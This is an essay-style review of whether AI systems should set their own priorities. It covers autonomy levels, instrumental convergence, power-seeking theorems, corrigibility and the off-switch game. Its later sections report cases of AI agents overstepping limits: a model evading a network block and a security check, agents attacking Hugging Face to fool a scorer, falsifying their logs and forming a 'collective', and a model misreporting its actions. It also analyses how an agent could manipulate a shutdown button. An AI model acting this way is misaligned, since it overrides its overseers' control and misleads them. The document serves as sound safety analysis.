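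*Tools want to become agents* adds that a tool might recommend being turned into an agent. The argument starts with someone asking for the best plan that uses only the energy, money and influence they control. They also control the AI, which may be their most effective resource, so the best plan may be to put it in charge. The "want" in the title is figurative, since a planner could reach this result without desiring anything. Users could refuse the plan or exclude the AI from the list of resources, but those precautions depend on understanding the plan. A plan that included installing a large piece of new software might turn the AI into an agent without making that obvious.

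A Scientist AI would have a similar weakness. If someone asked it how likely each possible action was to raise a company's profits, and a program carried out whichever action scored highest, the two together would be an agent. The Scientist AI's safety would depend on who could question it and who held a copy. A developer could refuse to connect it to such a program, but others could do so once the model was public.

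The loop is a problem for anyone who wants the model to remain a tool, but it is also evidence that general ability doesn't require self-direction. The program that repeats the question adds very little knowledge or reasoning, so most of the ability must have been in the model already.

*Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page that accompanies *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book on the dangers of superintelligence, argues that systems tend to become more driven as developers train them to be more effective, whether or not the developers want this. If so, leaving out the loop isn't enough to prevent self-direction. In one of the page's examples, OpenAI's o1 model broke out of a test environment to fix broken tests. The model exceeded its permissions, but it did so to complete a task that people had given it. The case therefore supports the claim that training can produce excessive persistence,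 but not that it produces a system with its own final aims.

### Setting autonomy separately

Developers can change how much a system does alone without changing the model. Feng and colleagues, in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025), define autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without its user's involvement. They illustrate this with one imaginary agent whose model, tools and surroundings stay the same. A user asks it for a report on the use of generative AI in the United States, and it handles the request in five ways:

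| Level | User's role | How they produce the report |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans and leads the research, and the agent suggests searches and summarises documents |
| 2 | Collaborator | They divide the work, and the user can edit the agent's work or take over |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent plans and does the work, and asks the user for preferences and advice |
| 4 | Approver | The agent works alone unless it needs a password, a decision on something consequential or help with a failure |
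| 5 | Observer | The agent does everything, and the user can only read its logs or switch it off |

A very capable agent can be at any level of this scale, whereas the scale in *Levels of AGI* links higher levels of autonomy to greater ability. The report provides an illustration, not an experiment, but ordinary software can impose most of the differences between levels. For example, a developer can make an agent pause before each purchase, however good it is at shopping.

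The levels are less informative about problem finding. Feng and colleagues define a user as whoever makes the initial request, so even a Level 5 agent is doing an assigned task. But a Level 1 agent may offer unrequested help, as long as it waits for approval before acting. A clinic system at this level, the lowest, could therefore notice the warm refrigerator, rank it above the booking software and tell the manager. It would have the abilities that matter most to the autonomy requirement but almost no freedom to act.

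Feng and colleagues propose "autonomy certificates" to keep agents at their intended levels. An independent body would test an agent and certify the highest level at which it may operate. The certificate would lapse if the developer gave the agent new tools or put it in a new setting. This would catch a developer who openly added a loop to a certified tool, but not someone who ignored the scheme. Feng and colleagues also recognise that levels can differ less in practice than their definitions suggest. A Level 4 agent that can earn money after one click of approval has similar risks to a Level 5 agent that needs no click, and bored users may approve everything.

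An agent's level of autonomy is also hard to measure. Feng and colleagues propose a test in which an agent first attempts tasks alone. If it falls short of a set standard, a person gives it approvals, then advice, and then more help until it succeeds. This measures the least help the agent needs, which depends heavily on its ability. An agent designed to consult people could pass alone and be rated Level 5. The test therefore partly restores the link between autonomy and capability that they want to break.

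Kasirzadeh and Gabriel compare existing systems on separate scales from 0 to 5. Besides autonomy and generality, they rate efficacy, or how much a system can affect its surroundings, and the complexity of the goals it can pursue:

| System | Autonomy | Generality | Efficacy | Goal complexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
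| Waymo self-driving car | 4 | 2 | 4 | 4 |

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rate Waymo's car as more autonomous but less general than ChatGPT-3.5. They rate Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with tools, as more autonomous than ChatGPT-3.5 and equally general. These ratings are judgements about four older systems, none with a generality above 3, so they can't show that autonomy and generality stay separate in an AGI. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also write that more general agents can set their own objectives across domains, which suggests they don't regard the two properties as fully independent.

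If autonomy is a choice, developers can choose not to make agents fully autonomous. Mitchell and colleagues (2025) argue for this in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*. They compare agents with different levels of autonomy and find that the risks to people increase as users give up more control. They consider the risks to safety the most worrying. Their conclusion allows for agents that work under human control. Feng and colleagues suggest that a fully autonomous agent might still be justified when it operates in a closed simulation, or when the material is so complex that human intervention would make the result worse. The second situation could become more common as systems improve, as it did in chess.

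### How companies sell and use agents

Companies have moved towards AI systems that can act. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel report that the software company Salesforce set a goal of one billion agents by the end of 2025, and that Microsoft and Anthropic released products that could act on a user's behalf. Aguirre notes that companies informally called 2025 "the year of the agent". By 2026, agents were running small shops and doing much of the work in AI companies' laboratories, although OpenAI's staff still set its research priorities.

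This is good evidence for Gwern's claim that AI that acts is more profitable than AI that only advises. It also confirms that tools are easy to turn into agents, since many of these products are language models with a few simple additions. It doesn't show that a system must act to be general, because companies can offer the same model as an assistant that answers questions. Nor does it show demand for systems that choose their own purposes.

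Wu and colleagues' teamwork benchmark bears more directly on whether ability brings initiative. Capable models such as GLM-5.3 almost always left unassigned problems alone, yet the six models rank in the same order on tasks solved and on initiative, from GPT-6 Astra at the top to Claude Haiku 5.5 at the bottom. Initiative may grow out of ability, as *Aren't AIs just tools?* would predict, or companies may deliberately train it into their best products because customers pay for it. A developer could help distinguish these explanations by training a leading model to wait for requests and measuring which of its other abilities declined.

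## Whether a system that sets its own priorities can be corrected

A system that decides what to do first must also decide how much weight to give people who tell it to stop. Suppose the clinic's manager sees the system moving patients' appointments and wants to switch it off for an hour while she checks its work. In the invented figures for Smith's rule, delaying work on the booking software, the refrigerator and the staff dispute causes a combined loss of 19 per hour. The system therefore counts the check as a loss of 19, with no gain to offset it unless the system allows for the possibility that it has made a mistake.

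A system that can find problems nobody has pointed out may come to resist correction even if nobody programmed it to. It may conclude that its own off switch is a problem, because being shut down, even for an hour, would delay all its other work.

### Instrumental convergence

Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argues that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have certain "drives", tendencies that will be present unless designers explicitly counteract them. His best-known example is a robot whose only goal is to play good chess. Even without a fear of death or an instinct for survival, the robot has a reason to prevent people from turning it off, because it can't play chess while it is off.

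The same reasoning applies to changing the robot's goal. If its owner reprograms it to play draughts, it will play less chess, so the change is bad by its present standard. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a conference talk, Omohundro adds that nearly any goal is easier to achieve with more energy, matter and computing time. He also expects an intelligent system to treat restrictions as problems to solve. For instance, if its designers forbid it to modify itself, it might build a second system to do the forbidden work.

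Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, calls this idea the "instrumental convergence thesis". Some instrumental goals would help an agent succeed across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Bostrom's examples are self-preservation, keeping one's final goals unchanged, becoming more intelligent, improving technology and acquiring resources. He finds the word "drive" misleading because it suggests an urge, and an agent can have good reasons to do something without feeling one, as most people do when they file their tax returns.

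Bostrom's argument for self-preservation applies to agents whose goals extend into the future. Even then, software that can copy itself may have little reason to protect any one copy, as long as some later system still pursues its goal. Such software could therefore resist retraining more than shutdown. Bostrom also describes agents that would willingly change their goals, for example to convince others that they will keep a bargain.

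### What the power-seeking theorems prove

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) expresses part of this argument mathematically. It uses Markov decision processes, which model an agent that moves between states by choosing actions and receives a reward that depends on its state. An agent's "power" in a state is roughly how well it could do from there, averaged over many possible reward functions. Suppose the reward in each state is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent that can never leave its current state can expect an average reward of 1/2, while one that can choose between two states and stay in the better one can expect 2/3.

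The main proof rearranges rewards among outcomes. Suppose the clinic's system can end up permanently off or running the clinic in one of three ways, and its goal gives each of the four outcomes a different reward. There are 24 ways to assign the rewards, and being off earns the most in only six. In the other 18, the system does best by staying on. In the video game Pac-Man, a player who dies can reach only one final state, while a player who stays alive can reach thousands. Turner and colleagues prove that avoiding immediate death is therefore the best policy for most reward functions, most of which look nothing like the game's own scoring.

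The result about shutdown depends on several conditions:

- The agent acts optimally in a world with a finite number of states, and always knows which state it is in.
- Shutdown is permanent, and staying on leaves more lasting outcomes within reach.
- The agent maximises its average reward over an unlimited future. An agent that cared only about its next reward need not have this tendency.
- "Most" counts every rearrangement of the rewards equally.

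The last condition limits what the theorem can predict, because developers don't choose goals at random and might choose one of the six arrangements in which being off comes first. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but think it may be hard to find one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking. They concede that even superhuman trained systems are rarely optimal, though they expect their main conclusions to generalise.

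*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) relaxes the first condition. It extends the result to many decision-makers that are not optimal, provided that changing some setting, such as the reward, can redirect them towards different outcomes. The result is therefore relevant to more systems, but it is still based on counting possible settings and doesn't show which one a developer will produce.

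Thorstad (2026) argues in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that the case for existential risk needs a strong version of the convergence thesis, which neither the informal arguments nor the theorems establish. Power could be useful to most agents without their pursuing it so far that they disempower humanity. The clinic's system might do its job better if it controlled the whole building, but trying to take control could lead the manager to remove it. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) partly defends the thesis, and argues that it predicts behaviour better when agents have a chance of absolute or near-absolute power. An agent with that much power would have less to fear from anyone's reaction, but the clinic's system has no chance of getting it.

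Sharadin points out in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that Bostrom's argument also needs an account of what it means to "promote" a goal. One difficulty is deciding what to compare an action with. If a system avoids shutdown, a well-run clinic may be more likely than if the system stayed off for ever, but less likely than if it stayed off for ten minutes while an engineer fixed a fault.

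### Whether trained systems have fixed goals

Both the informal argument and the theorems assume an agent with a stable goal that guides all its choices. Omohundro gives a reason to expect such an agent. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis could pay for one journey after another and end up where they started, with less money. The expected utility theorem, a result in economics, implies that an agent can avoid this kind of exploitation only if it acts as though it scored outcomes on a single scale and maximised its average score. Omohundro expects a system that can examine and improve itself to remove inconsistencies in its preferences, including ones that nobody has exploited yet.

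Bostrom is more cautious, arguing that an agent may lose little by being inconsistent if it rarely meets anyone who would exploit it, and that removing every inconsistency takes effort. He also notes that people often let their final goals drift, as when someone decides to have a child while expecting parenthood to change what they care about.

Critics have better evidence from current language models. Anthropic's shopkeeping model, Claudius, planned to end discounts but abandoned the plan within days, and the research agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested drifted from their instructions. It is hard to see how a system that can't keep to a plan for a week would protect the same final goal for years.

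This objection refutes the claim that every advanced system will resist correction, but inconsistency doesn't make a system safe to correct. A system that pursues a goal only briefly could still disable a monitor in that time, and one that forgets its instructions may also forget an instruction to accept shutdown. Systems may also become more consistent, because developers are training models to keep working towards a goal on longer tasks.

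### The shutdown button

If a system might have reasons to resist correction, designers could try to remove those reasons. In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) call a system "corrigible" if it cooperates with what its creators regard as a correction. Such a system must at least tolerate their attempts to change it or turn it off, must not deceive or manipulate them, and should repair broken safety measures or report that they are broken. It must also preserve people's ability to correct it when it modifies itself or builds other systems.

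They study a simple case, an agent with a shutdown button, and look for a utility function (a rule that scores outcomes) which meets five requirements:

1. The agent shuts down when someone presses the button.
2. It has no incentive to prevent people from pressing the button.
3. It has no incentive to press the button itself or cause someone else to.
4. It builds other agents only if they also obey the button.
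5. Otherwise, it pursues its normal goal.

An obvious approach is to reward the agent for shutting down when someone presses the button, but the reward has to be the right size. Suppose normal operation is worth 10 to the clinic's system, shutting down on request is worth c, and the manager has a 50% chance of pressing the button. By hiding a mistake, at a cost of 1 to its normal work, the system could reduce that chance to 10%:

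- behaving normally: 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × c = 5 + 0.5c
- hiding the mistake: 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × c = 8.1 + 0.1c

The system does better by hiding the mistake whenever c is below 7.75. If it could instead raise the chance of shutdown to 90% by alarming the manager, also at a loss of 1, it would do so whenever c was above 10.25. A reward between these figures would remove both incentives, but the range shrinks as the loss from manipulation gets smaller. If manipulation involved no loss, only a reward of exactly 10 would remove both.

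The value of normal operation also changes with circumstances, so a fixed reward would soon be wrong. A technique called "utility indifference" keeps adjusting the reward so that the agent expects to do equally well whether or not someone presses the button. Soares and colleagues prove that such an agent shuts down when told to, and gives up nothing to change the chance of being told. But the technique fails their fourth requirement. If the clinic's system wrote a program to control the refrigerators, it would not spend even a minute making that program obey the button, because the adjusted reward would make up for any loss at shutdown.

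The technique can also give the agent an incentive to cause its own shutdown. Suppose the agent expects a score of 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails, for an average of 5. It could build a mechanical arm that presses the shutdown button whenever the coin lands tails. The button would then stay unpressed only after heads, so the agent would expect 10 in that case, and the technique would make shutdown worth 10 as well. The agent's expected score would rise from 5 to 10, even though the coin's odds hadn't changed.

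Putting correction above every other aim doesn't solve the problem either. Soares and colleagues warn that an agent told to preserve its shutdown behaviour at all costs might waste resources repeatedly checking that it could still shut down. They also doubt that penalties for deception would be enough, since an agent with a reason to deceive would look for methods that the penalty's definition didn't cover. They leave the problem unsolved but don't prove that a solution is impossible, and they suggest that one may require abandoning utility maximisation.

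### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a robot that tries to maximise what a particular person values but isn't sure what that is. The robot can act without permission, switch itself off, or propose an action and wait. If it waits, the person can allow the action or switch the robot off. A person who judges correctly will stop only harmful actions, so the robot loses nothing by waiting, and it gains if the action might be good or bad.

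At the clinic, the refrigerator has been warm for hours, and the system is considering whether to discard the vaccines. Discarding them is worth +10 if they are spoiled, which has a probability of 0.8, and −20 if they are still usable:

| Choice | If spoiled (0.8) | If usable (0.2) | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discard them without asking | +10 | −20 | 4 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ask someone who always judges rightly | +10 | 0 | 8 |

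Asking doubles the average value because the person prevents the system from throwing away good vaccines. Now suppose the person gives the wrong answer with probability e, whether or not the vaccines are spoiled:

value of asking = 0.8 × (1 − e) × 10 + 0.2 × e × (−20) = 8 − 12e

Asking is worth more than 4, the value of acting alone, only when e is below one third. If the person answered by tossing a coin, asking would be worth 2. Asking helps only because the person's answer is evidence of whether the action is good. A power cut could also stop the system, but that would not be evidence that the system was wrong.

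The more confident the system is, the less often a person can err before asking becomes worse than acting alone. If the system were 95% sure the vaccines were spoiled, asking would be better only if the person erred less than about 9.5% of the time. At 99%, the limit would be about 2%. If the system were certain, discarding the vaccines would be worth 10. Asking a perfect judge would be worth no more than that, and any chance of a mistaken refusal would make asking worse. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove more generally that if a robot is certain of what a person values, deferring is its best choice only if that person is perfectly rational.

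Sometimes a system should not defer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car should not let the toddler switch it off, because its task is clear and the toddler can't judge whether it is driving well. But a system could wrongly conclude that the clinic's manager can't judge its work either.

Making a system as uncertain as possible doesn't solve the problem either. A system that was unsure about everything would ask the manager about every reading and appointment, so she might as well do the work herself. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, extra uncertainty strengthened the robot's incentive to wait but eventually made it less useful. The loss was greater when the robot had more actions to choose from, as a system with a broad mandate usually does.

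### When the system sets the weights

The system's choice depends on the values of +10 and −20, which it may get wrong. If the manager cares about wasted vaccines but the system gives them no weight, it will value discarding the vaccines at +10 whether or not they are spoiled. It will then value acting alone at 10 and asking a manager who always judges correctly by her own values at only 8, because she will refuse permission in the 20% of cases where the vaccines are usable. A manager who is better at protecting usable vaccines will therefore stop the system more often from doing what it considers best.

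A system can end up in this position without having any goals of its own. It may have relied on its training to decide how much weight to give each aim in a vague mandate, and become too sure of those weights. It would treat the manager's refusal as a reason to change them if it still regarded them as guesses about what she wants, but as an error if it regarded them as settled. Deference therefore depends on the system being uncertain about what people value and trusting their judgement, and a system that sets its own weights may lack both that uncertainty and that trust.

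Soares and colleagues argue that building uncertainty about values into a system isn't enough to keep it correctable, because the rule for resolving the uncertainty may itself be wrong. They imagine an agent that aims to maximise people's internal satisfaction but is unsure what satisfies them. It might investigate whether opiates or stimulants work better, and they would expect it to resist attempts to stop it from drugging people. Its designers may have assumed they could correct it by expressing dissatisfaction, but under its rule, the drugs would remove that dissatisfaction.

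A system may also be able to learn without asking a person. Suppose a test could show for certain whether the vaccines were spoiled, but running it reduced the payoff by 1. Testing and then acting would be worth 7, which is better than asking anyone who erred more than one time in twelve. Relying on the test is harmless if the only question is whether the vaccines are spoiled. But the manager may also want to keep the spoiled batch as evidence for an insurance claim, which no test of the vaccines would reveal. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues recognise the wider danger that a robot with other sources of information might disable its off switch first, then learn what it needs and decide for itself.

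### Later versions of the game

The original analysis used convenient assumptions about the robot's beliefs and the person's mistakes. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) allows any beliefs and any pattern of mistakes, and finds that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) models a robot that learns a person's preferences from what the person communicates. If the person is fully rational, the robot never disables its off switch. If the person's rationality is limited, the robot leaves the switch alone only if it is uncertain, and even then it may disable it. The practical advice is to avoid building AI systems on models that ignore uncertainty.

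People also make mistakes because they lack information the system has. The manager may reason perfectly and still refuse permission to discard spoiled vaccines if the system has read the temperature log and she hasn't. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) studies games in which the human and the AI have different information. Letting them communicate never makes the best achievable result worse, but limited communication can make the AI defer less often. A short report from the system could therefore help the clinic without giving the manager more control.

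These results show what an ideal agent would do under stated assumptions. Today's language models don't explicitly calculate the value of asking before each action, so the off-switch game is more useful for guiding designers than for predicting how a particular model will behave. The game also assumes that the robot's purpose is to serve the person at the switch, and training a system to have that purpose is a large part of the problem.

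### Tasks, mandates and own ends

The concern applies differently depending on how much direction people give a system:

| | Assigned task | Broad mandate | Own ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reason to avoid shutdown | Until the task is finished | As long as the mandate lasts | As long as its aims require |
| Reason to resist a change of goal | Weak beyond the task | Stronger, if it is sure of its own reading of the mandate | Strong, unless it is willing to revise its aims |
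| What a correction reveals | What the person wanted done | What the purpose means | What people want, which may not matter to the system |

An assigned task usually gives a system the least reason to resist correction, because the task ends and little depends on what happens to the system afterwards. But even a short assignment can cause trouble. Bostrom describes an agent told to make 32 paperclips that keeps acquiring resources so that it can repeatedly check that it has made exactly 32. Each check adds less confidence than the last, but the agent has no reason to stop if there is no penalty for checking. A deadline or a penalty for using resources could give it a reason to stop.

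A broad mandate has no natural end, so the system's reasons to stay switched on and gather resources can last for years. It may also encounter situations the manager never considered. But the mandate is still the manager's. If she has told the system to run the clinic well *as she would judge it*, her switching it off is evidence about what the instruction means. This case fits the off-switch game best and offers the best hope of combining self-direction with correction. That hope depends on the system continuing to treat its own priorities as provisional.

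A system with its own goals might still obey people to avoid punishment or gain their help, but Bostrom warns against relying on such reasons because they can disappear when the system's situation changes. He also argues that almost any level of intelligence could in principle accompany almost any final goal, so greater intelligence would not necessarily solve the problem. The system might value human oversight for its own sake, but a strongly autonomous system, in Yamada's sense, can rewrite its goals and so could later stop valuing oversight.

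## What systems have done on their own initiative, and the limits set on them

In 2025 and 2026, AI companies reported several cases in which their systems did things nobody had asked for. A system can overstep by pursuing a new end that no person gave it, or by pursuing an assigned end through means that nobody authorised. If the clinic's system began collecting donations for an animal shelter, it would have a new end. If it bought a refrigerator with the manager's credit card, it would still be trying to keep the clinic running well, but by unauthorised means. Fears about self-directed AI, such as Wheeler's, mostly concern new ends, so it matters which kind of overstepping has occurred.

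### Emails to the regulators

Anthropic publishes a "system card" with each new model, reporting how the model behaved in tests. In one test described in the 2025 card on Claude Opus 4, the model worked as an assistant in a simulated drug company. Anthropic gave it standing instructions to "act boldly in service of your values" and to follow its conscience even against routine procedures. While looking into a simple question from a simulated employee, the model found evidence that executives planned to hide 55 serious adverse events from the American drug regulator. Before the employee could intervene, it emailed the evidence to the regulator and other officials, and copied in a news organisation.

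Of the reported cases, this one comes closest to a model adopting a new goal, because nobody had assigned it to protect patients from the company. But its instructions told it to serve integrity, transparency and public welfare. This gave the model something like a broad and very vague mandate, and it decided what the mandate required and whom to tell. Anthropic saw similar but less extreme actions under subtler instructions, which suggests that training had already given the model some of these priorities.

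Anthropic says this kind of intervention may be right in principle but could misfire when an agent has incomplete or misleading information. It advised users to be careful with instructions that invite initiative. An automated check of 414 test conversations found 58 in which Opus 4 took surprising, high-impact actions without a direct prompt, compared with 45 for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 36 for Claude Sonnet 4. Many of these tests were designed to provoke such behavior, so the rate is a poor guide to everyday use. In ordinary programming, the model showed milder initiative, tending to tidy the surrounding code when someone asked for one specific change.

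Later cards show mixed progress. Anthropic judged Claude Opus 4.6 well aligned overall, but observed more "overly agentic behavior" when the model operated a computer. In tests, Anthropic found Claude Mythos 5 roughly comparable to Opus 4.8, but Mythos 5 still sometimes took reckless or destructive actions, which Anthropic describes as "in service of a user's goals". In those cases, the model went wrong in how it pursued a goal the user had set.

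### A result posted in the wrong place

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model designed to work alone for very long periods. The model had already disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. In one internal test, it worked on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. It was instructed to post the results only to Slack, a workplace messaging service, but the contest rules called for results on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The test environment blocked outside access. Earlier models had given up at that point, but this one spent an hour finding a way past the block and then published the results on GitHub.

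OpenAI quickly withdrew the submission, but other contestants had already seen the new method. Several later records built on it, including one by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, which credited the source.

The model had two conflicting instructions and followed the wrong one, so it did not invent the aim of sharing its results. Most employees would know without thinking that a direct order from their employer outranks a contest's standard rules, and the block should have removed any doubt. The model failed to prioritise its instructions correctly, and this led it to use means nobody had authorised.

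In another case, the model found that other systems had solved its problem, and it tried to obtain their private solutions. When a security check stopped it, it worked around the check. It told the user it was doing so, but it did not have permission.

OpenAI paused access to the model and turned these failures into new tests. It also trained the model to remember instructions better during long tasks. Because a series of steps can be unacceptable even when each step looks acceptable, OpenAI added a monitor that follows the whole task and can pause it and alert the user. The company replayed a small set of the earlier situations, and the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions. It judged the missed actions to be of low severity. In one of them, the model issued a command to stop every process it had permission to stop, but the command never took effect. OpenAI then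 restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention over the next several weeks.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI tested several models on ExploitGym, a set of computer security exercises. Each agent had to use a specified software flaw to retrieve hidden data. OpenAI meant the agents to work separately and without the internet. But METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them began exchanging messages, and that about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents ran commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data.

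Many of these agents had impossible tasks, because the flaw they were supposed to use could not produce the flag. Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 exercises, and 93% of the exercises the agents discussed with one another came from those 198. The agents soon worked out the correct flags by cheating, but they had read the ExploitGym paper and believed that the scoring program would also check how they had found the flags. They looked for ways to fool the scorer, and METR concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they already had.

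METR based its finding about motive partly on labels that AI systems gave to the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. Of these, 97 showed an interest in the scorer and 89 in finding solutions or records of other attempts. Understanding the scorer was the main motive for about 60 agents, and finding solutions or records was the main motive for about 30. METR did not have time to check these labels carefully. In July, Fortune (2026) had reported that the agents were looking for answers that would let them pass, and OpenAI's August account still calls the search for solutions a primary driver. Under either explanation, the agents were pursuing the goal OpenAI had assigned them, which was to pass the test.

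Many agents recognised that they were exceeding their instructions. One wrote that the attack was "outside intended scope", then added, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few held back. One refused to take part because the activity was malicious, and another vetoed a plan to email a researcher for access to data because this would have meant manipulating a real person.

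METR found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none of them did. One reasoned that reporting some exposed passwords was not its task. In terms of the autonomy requirement, these agents had noticed a serious problem on their own but were not inclined to tell anyone responsible for it.

Some of the agents' behaviour is hard to describe as only a use of unauthorised means, because they helped one another when nobody had assigned them to. OpenAI found that some stopped reasoning about their own tasks and gathered access, information and passwords for what they called the "collective". Others ran experiments so that the rest could learn from the results, even though this was likely to ruin their own tasks. OpenAI believes that the unauthorised communication grew out of training in which agents legitimately work together, and it lists agents adopting goals from one another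 as one cause of the incident.

Helping the collective was therefore a new end for an individual agent, though the agent had picked it up from others. The collective was still mostly trying to pass tests that OpenAI had set. METR also found that agents often had no clear idea how attacking Hugging Face would help and hoped to find something useful. Agents can apparently keep pursuing a goal that began as a means, such as gaining more access, after its link to the original purpose has become very weak.

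The incident partly fits Bostrom's account of instrumental goals. The agents collected resources, as he predicted, but some knowingly risked ending their own runs. He had allowed that software that can copy itself might do this.

METR's evidence has weaknesses. Its three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI systems to read about 1,300 very long transcripts. OpenAI could also redact non-public information, though METR reports that the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions except where noted. Some agents had tampered with the records of their own actions, and METR found small falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts. In the cases METR saw, the agents reasoned about deceiving the automated scorer, not people. But investigators depend on the same records, so such tampering threatens oversight whatever its purpose.

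Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on 13 July. Some agents then returned to OpenAI's systems and gained administrator control of a research cluster. An alert on 19 July led OpenAI to investigate, and the company began stopping the tests. An OpenAI team had seen agents exchanging messages in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July did not know how significant this was. After the incident, OpenAI quarantined the model most responsible, delayed some training and spent more on monitoring its models' reasoning. In a later system card, Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic alignment risk from "very low" to "low", citing recent disclosures about how models behaved in cybersecurity tests.

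### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

In late September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the company designed the model to handle more complex tasks with less human help. In internal tests, the model tended to exceed what users had authorised without checking with them, and sometimes did not accurately report what it had done. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* adds that it sometimes used outside tools or services even when this could be unsafe.

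These reports describe a model that was too persistent with tasks people had given it, so this is another case of a system using unauthorised means. The model's inaccurate reporting makes the fault worse, because users can't correct an action they don't know about.

Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the new model had improved on "model laziness", or stopping before a task is complete, but had become worse at staying within its permitted scope. Training a model to push through obstacles can make it exceed its scope if it treats a missing permission as another obstacle. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* reports that OpenAI will look for the root cause and use the same base model for later versions of GPT-6.

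Results for the previous model, GPT-6 Astra, show how much such findings depend on the test. OpenAI reported that it stayed within its authorised scope better than GPT-5.6 Sol did. But in simulations by the UK's AI Security Institute, GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks through other people's software in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that the model sometimes reasoned that an action was out of scope and took it anyway, for example because nobody had explicitly forbidden it. The institute ran these tests without OpenAI's standard safeguards, and noted that the model may have behaved differently because it was aware of being in a simulation. Both results could be right if the model respects limits in most of its work but not in security exercises.

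### Rules for acting, asking and objecting

A system can be dangerous without having goals of its own. People had set the main goal in nearly all of these cases, so a ban on systems with their own goals would have prevented very little of the harm. Rules about initiative therefore also have to cover the means a system chooses to reach the goals people give it.

In January 2026, Anthropic published a constitution describing how it wants its Claude models to behave. Claude should express disagreement by raising concerns, proposing alternatives, asking for further authorisation or declining to take part. It should not take high-stakes actions that the people it works for have forbidden or would forbid if asked, so it cannot assume that such an action is allowed just because nobody mentioned it.

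The constitution also says that on long tasks, where waiting for people can waste a lot of time, Claude should look for ways to ask questions while continuing other work, and should keep its choices clear and reversible. Anthropic thinks a pause is most likely to be worthwhile just before a destructive action. It would also much rather Claude reported that it could not do a task than got around a safeguard. OpenAI's agents faced that choice when their exercises turned out to be impossible. For now, Anthropic wants Claude to basically rule out reporting misconduct to outsiders without authorisation, because Claude's judgement is not yet good enough and mistakes could be serious. An assistant that followed this rule at the simulated drug company would have confronted the employee or refused to continue, unless it took "act boldly" as authorisation.

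OpenAI's Model Spec is a public description of how its models should behave. In the late 2025 version, models may pursue only goals that follow from their instructions and from the Spec itself. They may not adopt self-preservation, accumulating resources or enforcing laws and morals as ends in themselves. Under the Spec, agents should also work within an agreed "scope of autonomy", which sets out which subgoals they may pursue, which side effects are acceptable, how they should handle uncertainty, and when they must stop until someone renews their permission.

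Neither document guarantees how a model will behave, since each company still has to train its models to follow the rules. Months after OpenAI published its rules on scope, its agents attacked Hugging Face, although the main model involved was a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release.

Once it applies, Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. These people must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for malfunctions, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it safely. They must also be able to stay alert to "automation bias", the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. The oversight has to match the system's risks, autonomy and setting, so Article 14 does not generally require a person to approve each action.

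People who can stop a system must also do so in time. On 20 September 2026, another OpenAI model, which was supposed to be training offline, reached a public chatbot. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that a monitor alerted the company after 15 minutes, but that the training run did not stop until about two and a half hours later.

### Report, move or discard

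The clinic's system could respond to the warm refrigerator in three ways. It could tell the manager, have someone move the vaccines to a working refrigerator, or have someone throw them away. All of these could serve the manager's purpose, but they differ in how easily people can undo them:

| Action | Can people undo it? | What the companies' rules imply | What Article 14 would add, where it applies |
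|---|---|---|---|
| Report the problem | There is little to undo | Do it immediately | Staff can see the reading and judge the warning |
| Move the vaccines | Mostly | Do it if the agreed scope allows, otherwise ask | Staff can stop or reverse the move |
| Discard the vaccines | No | Ask first | Staff can overrule the recommendation |

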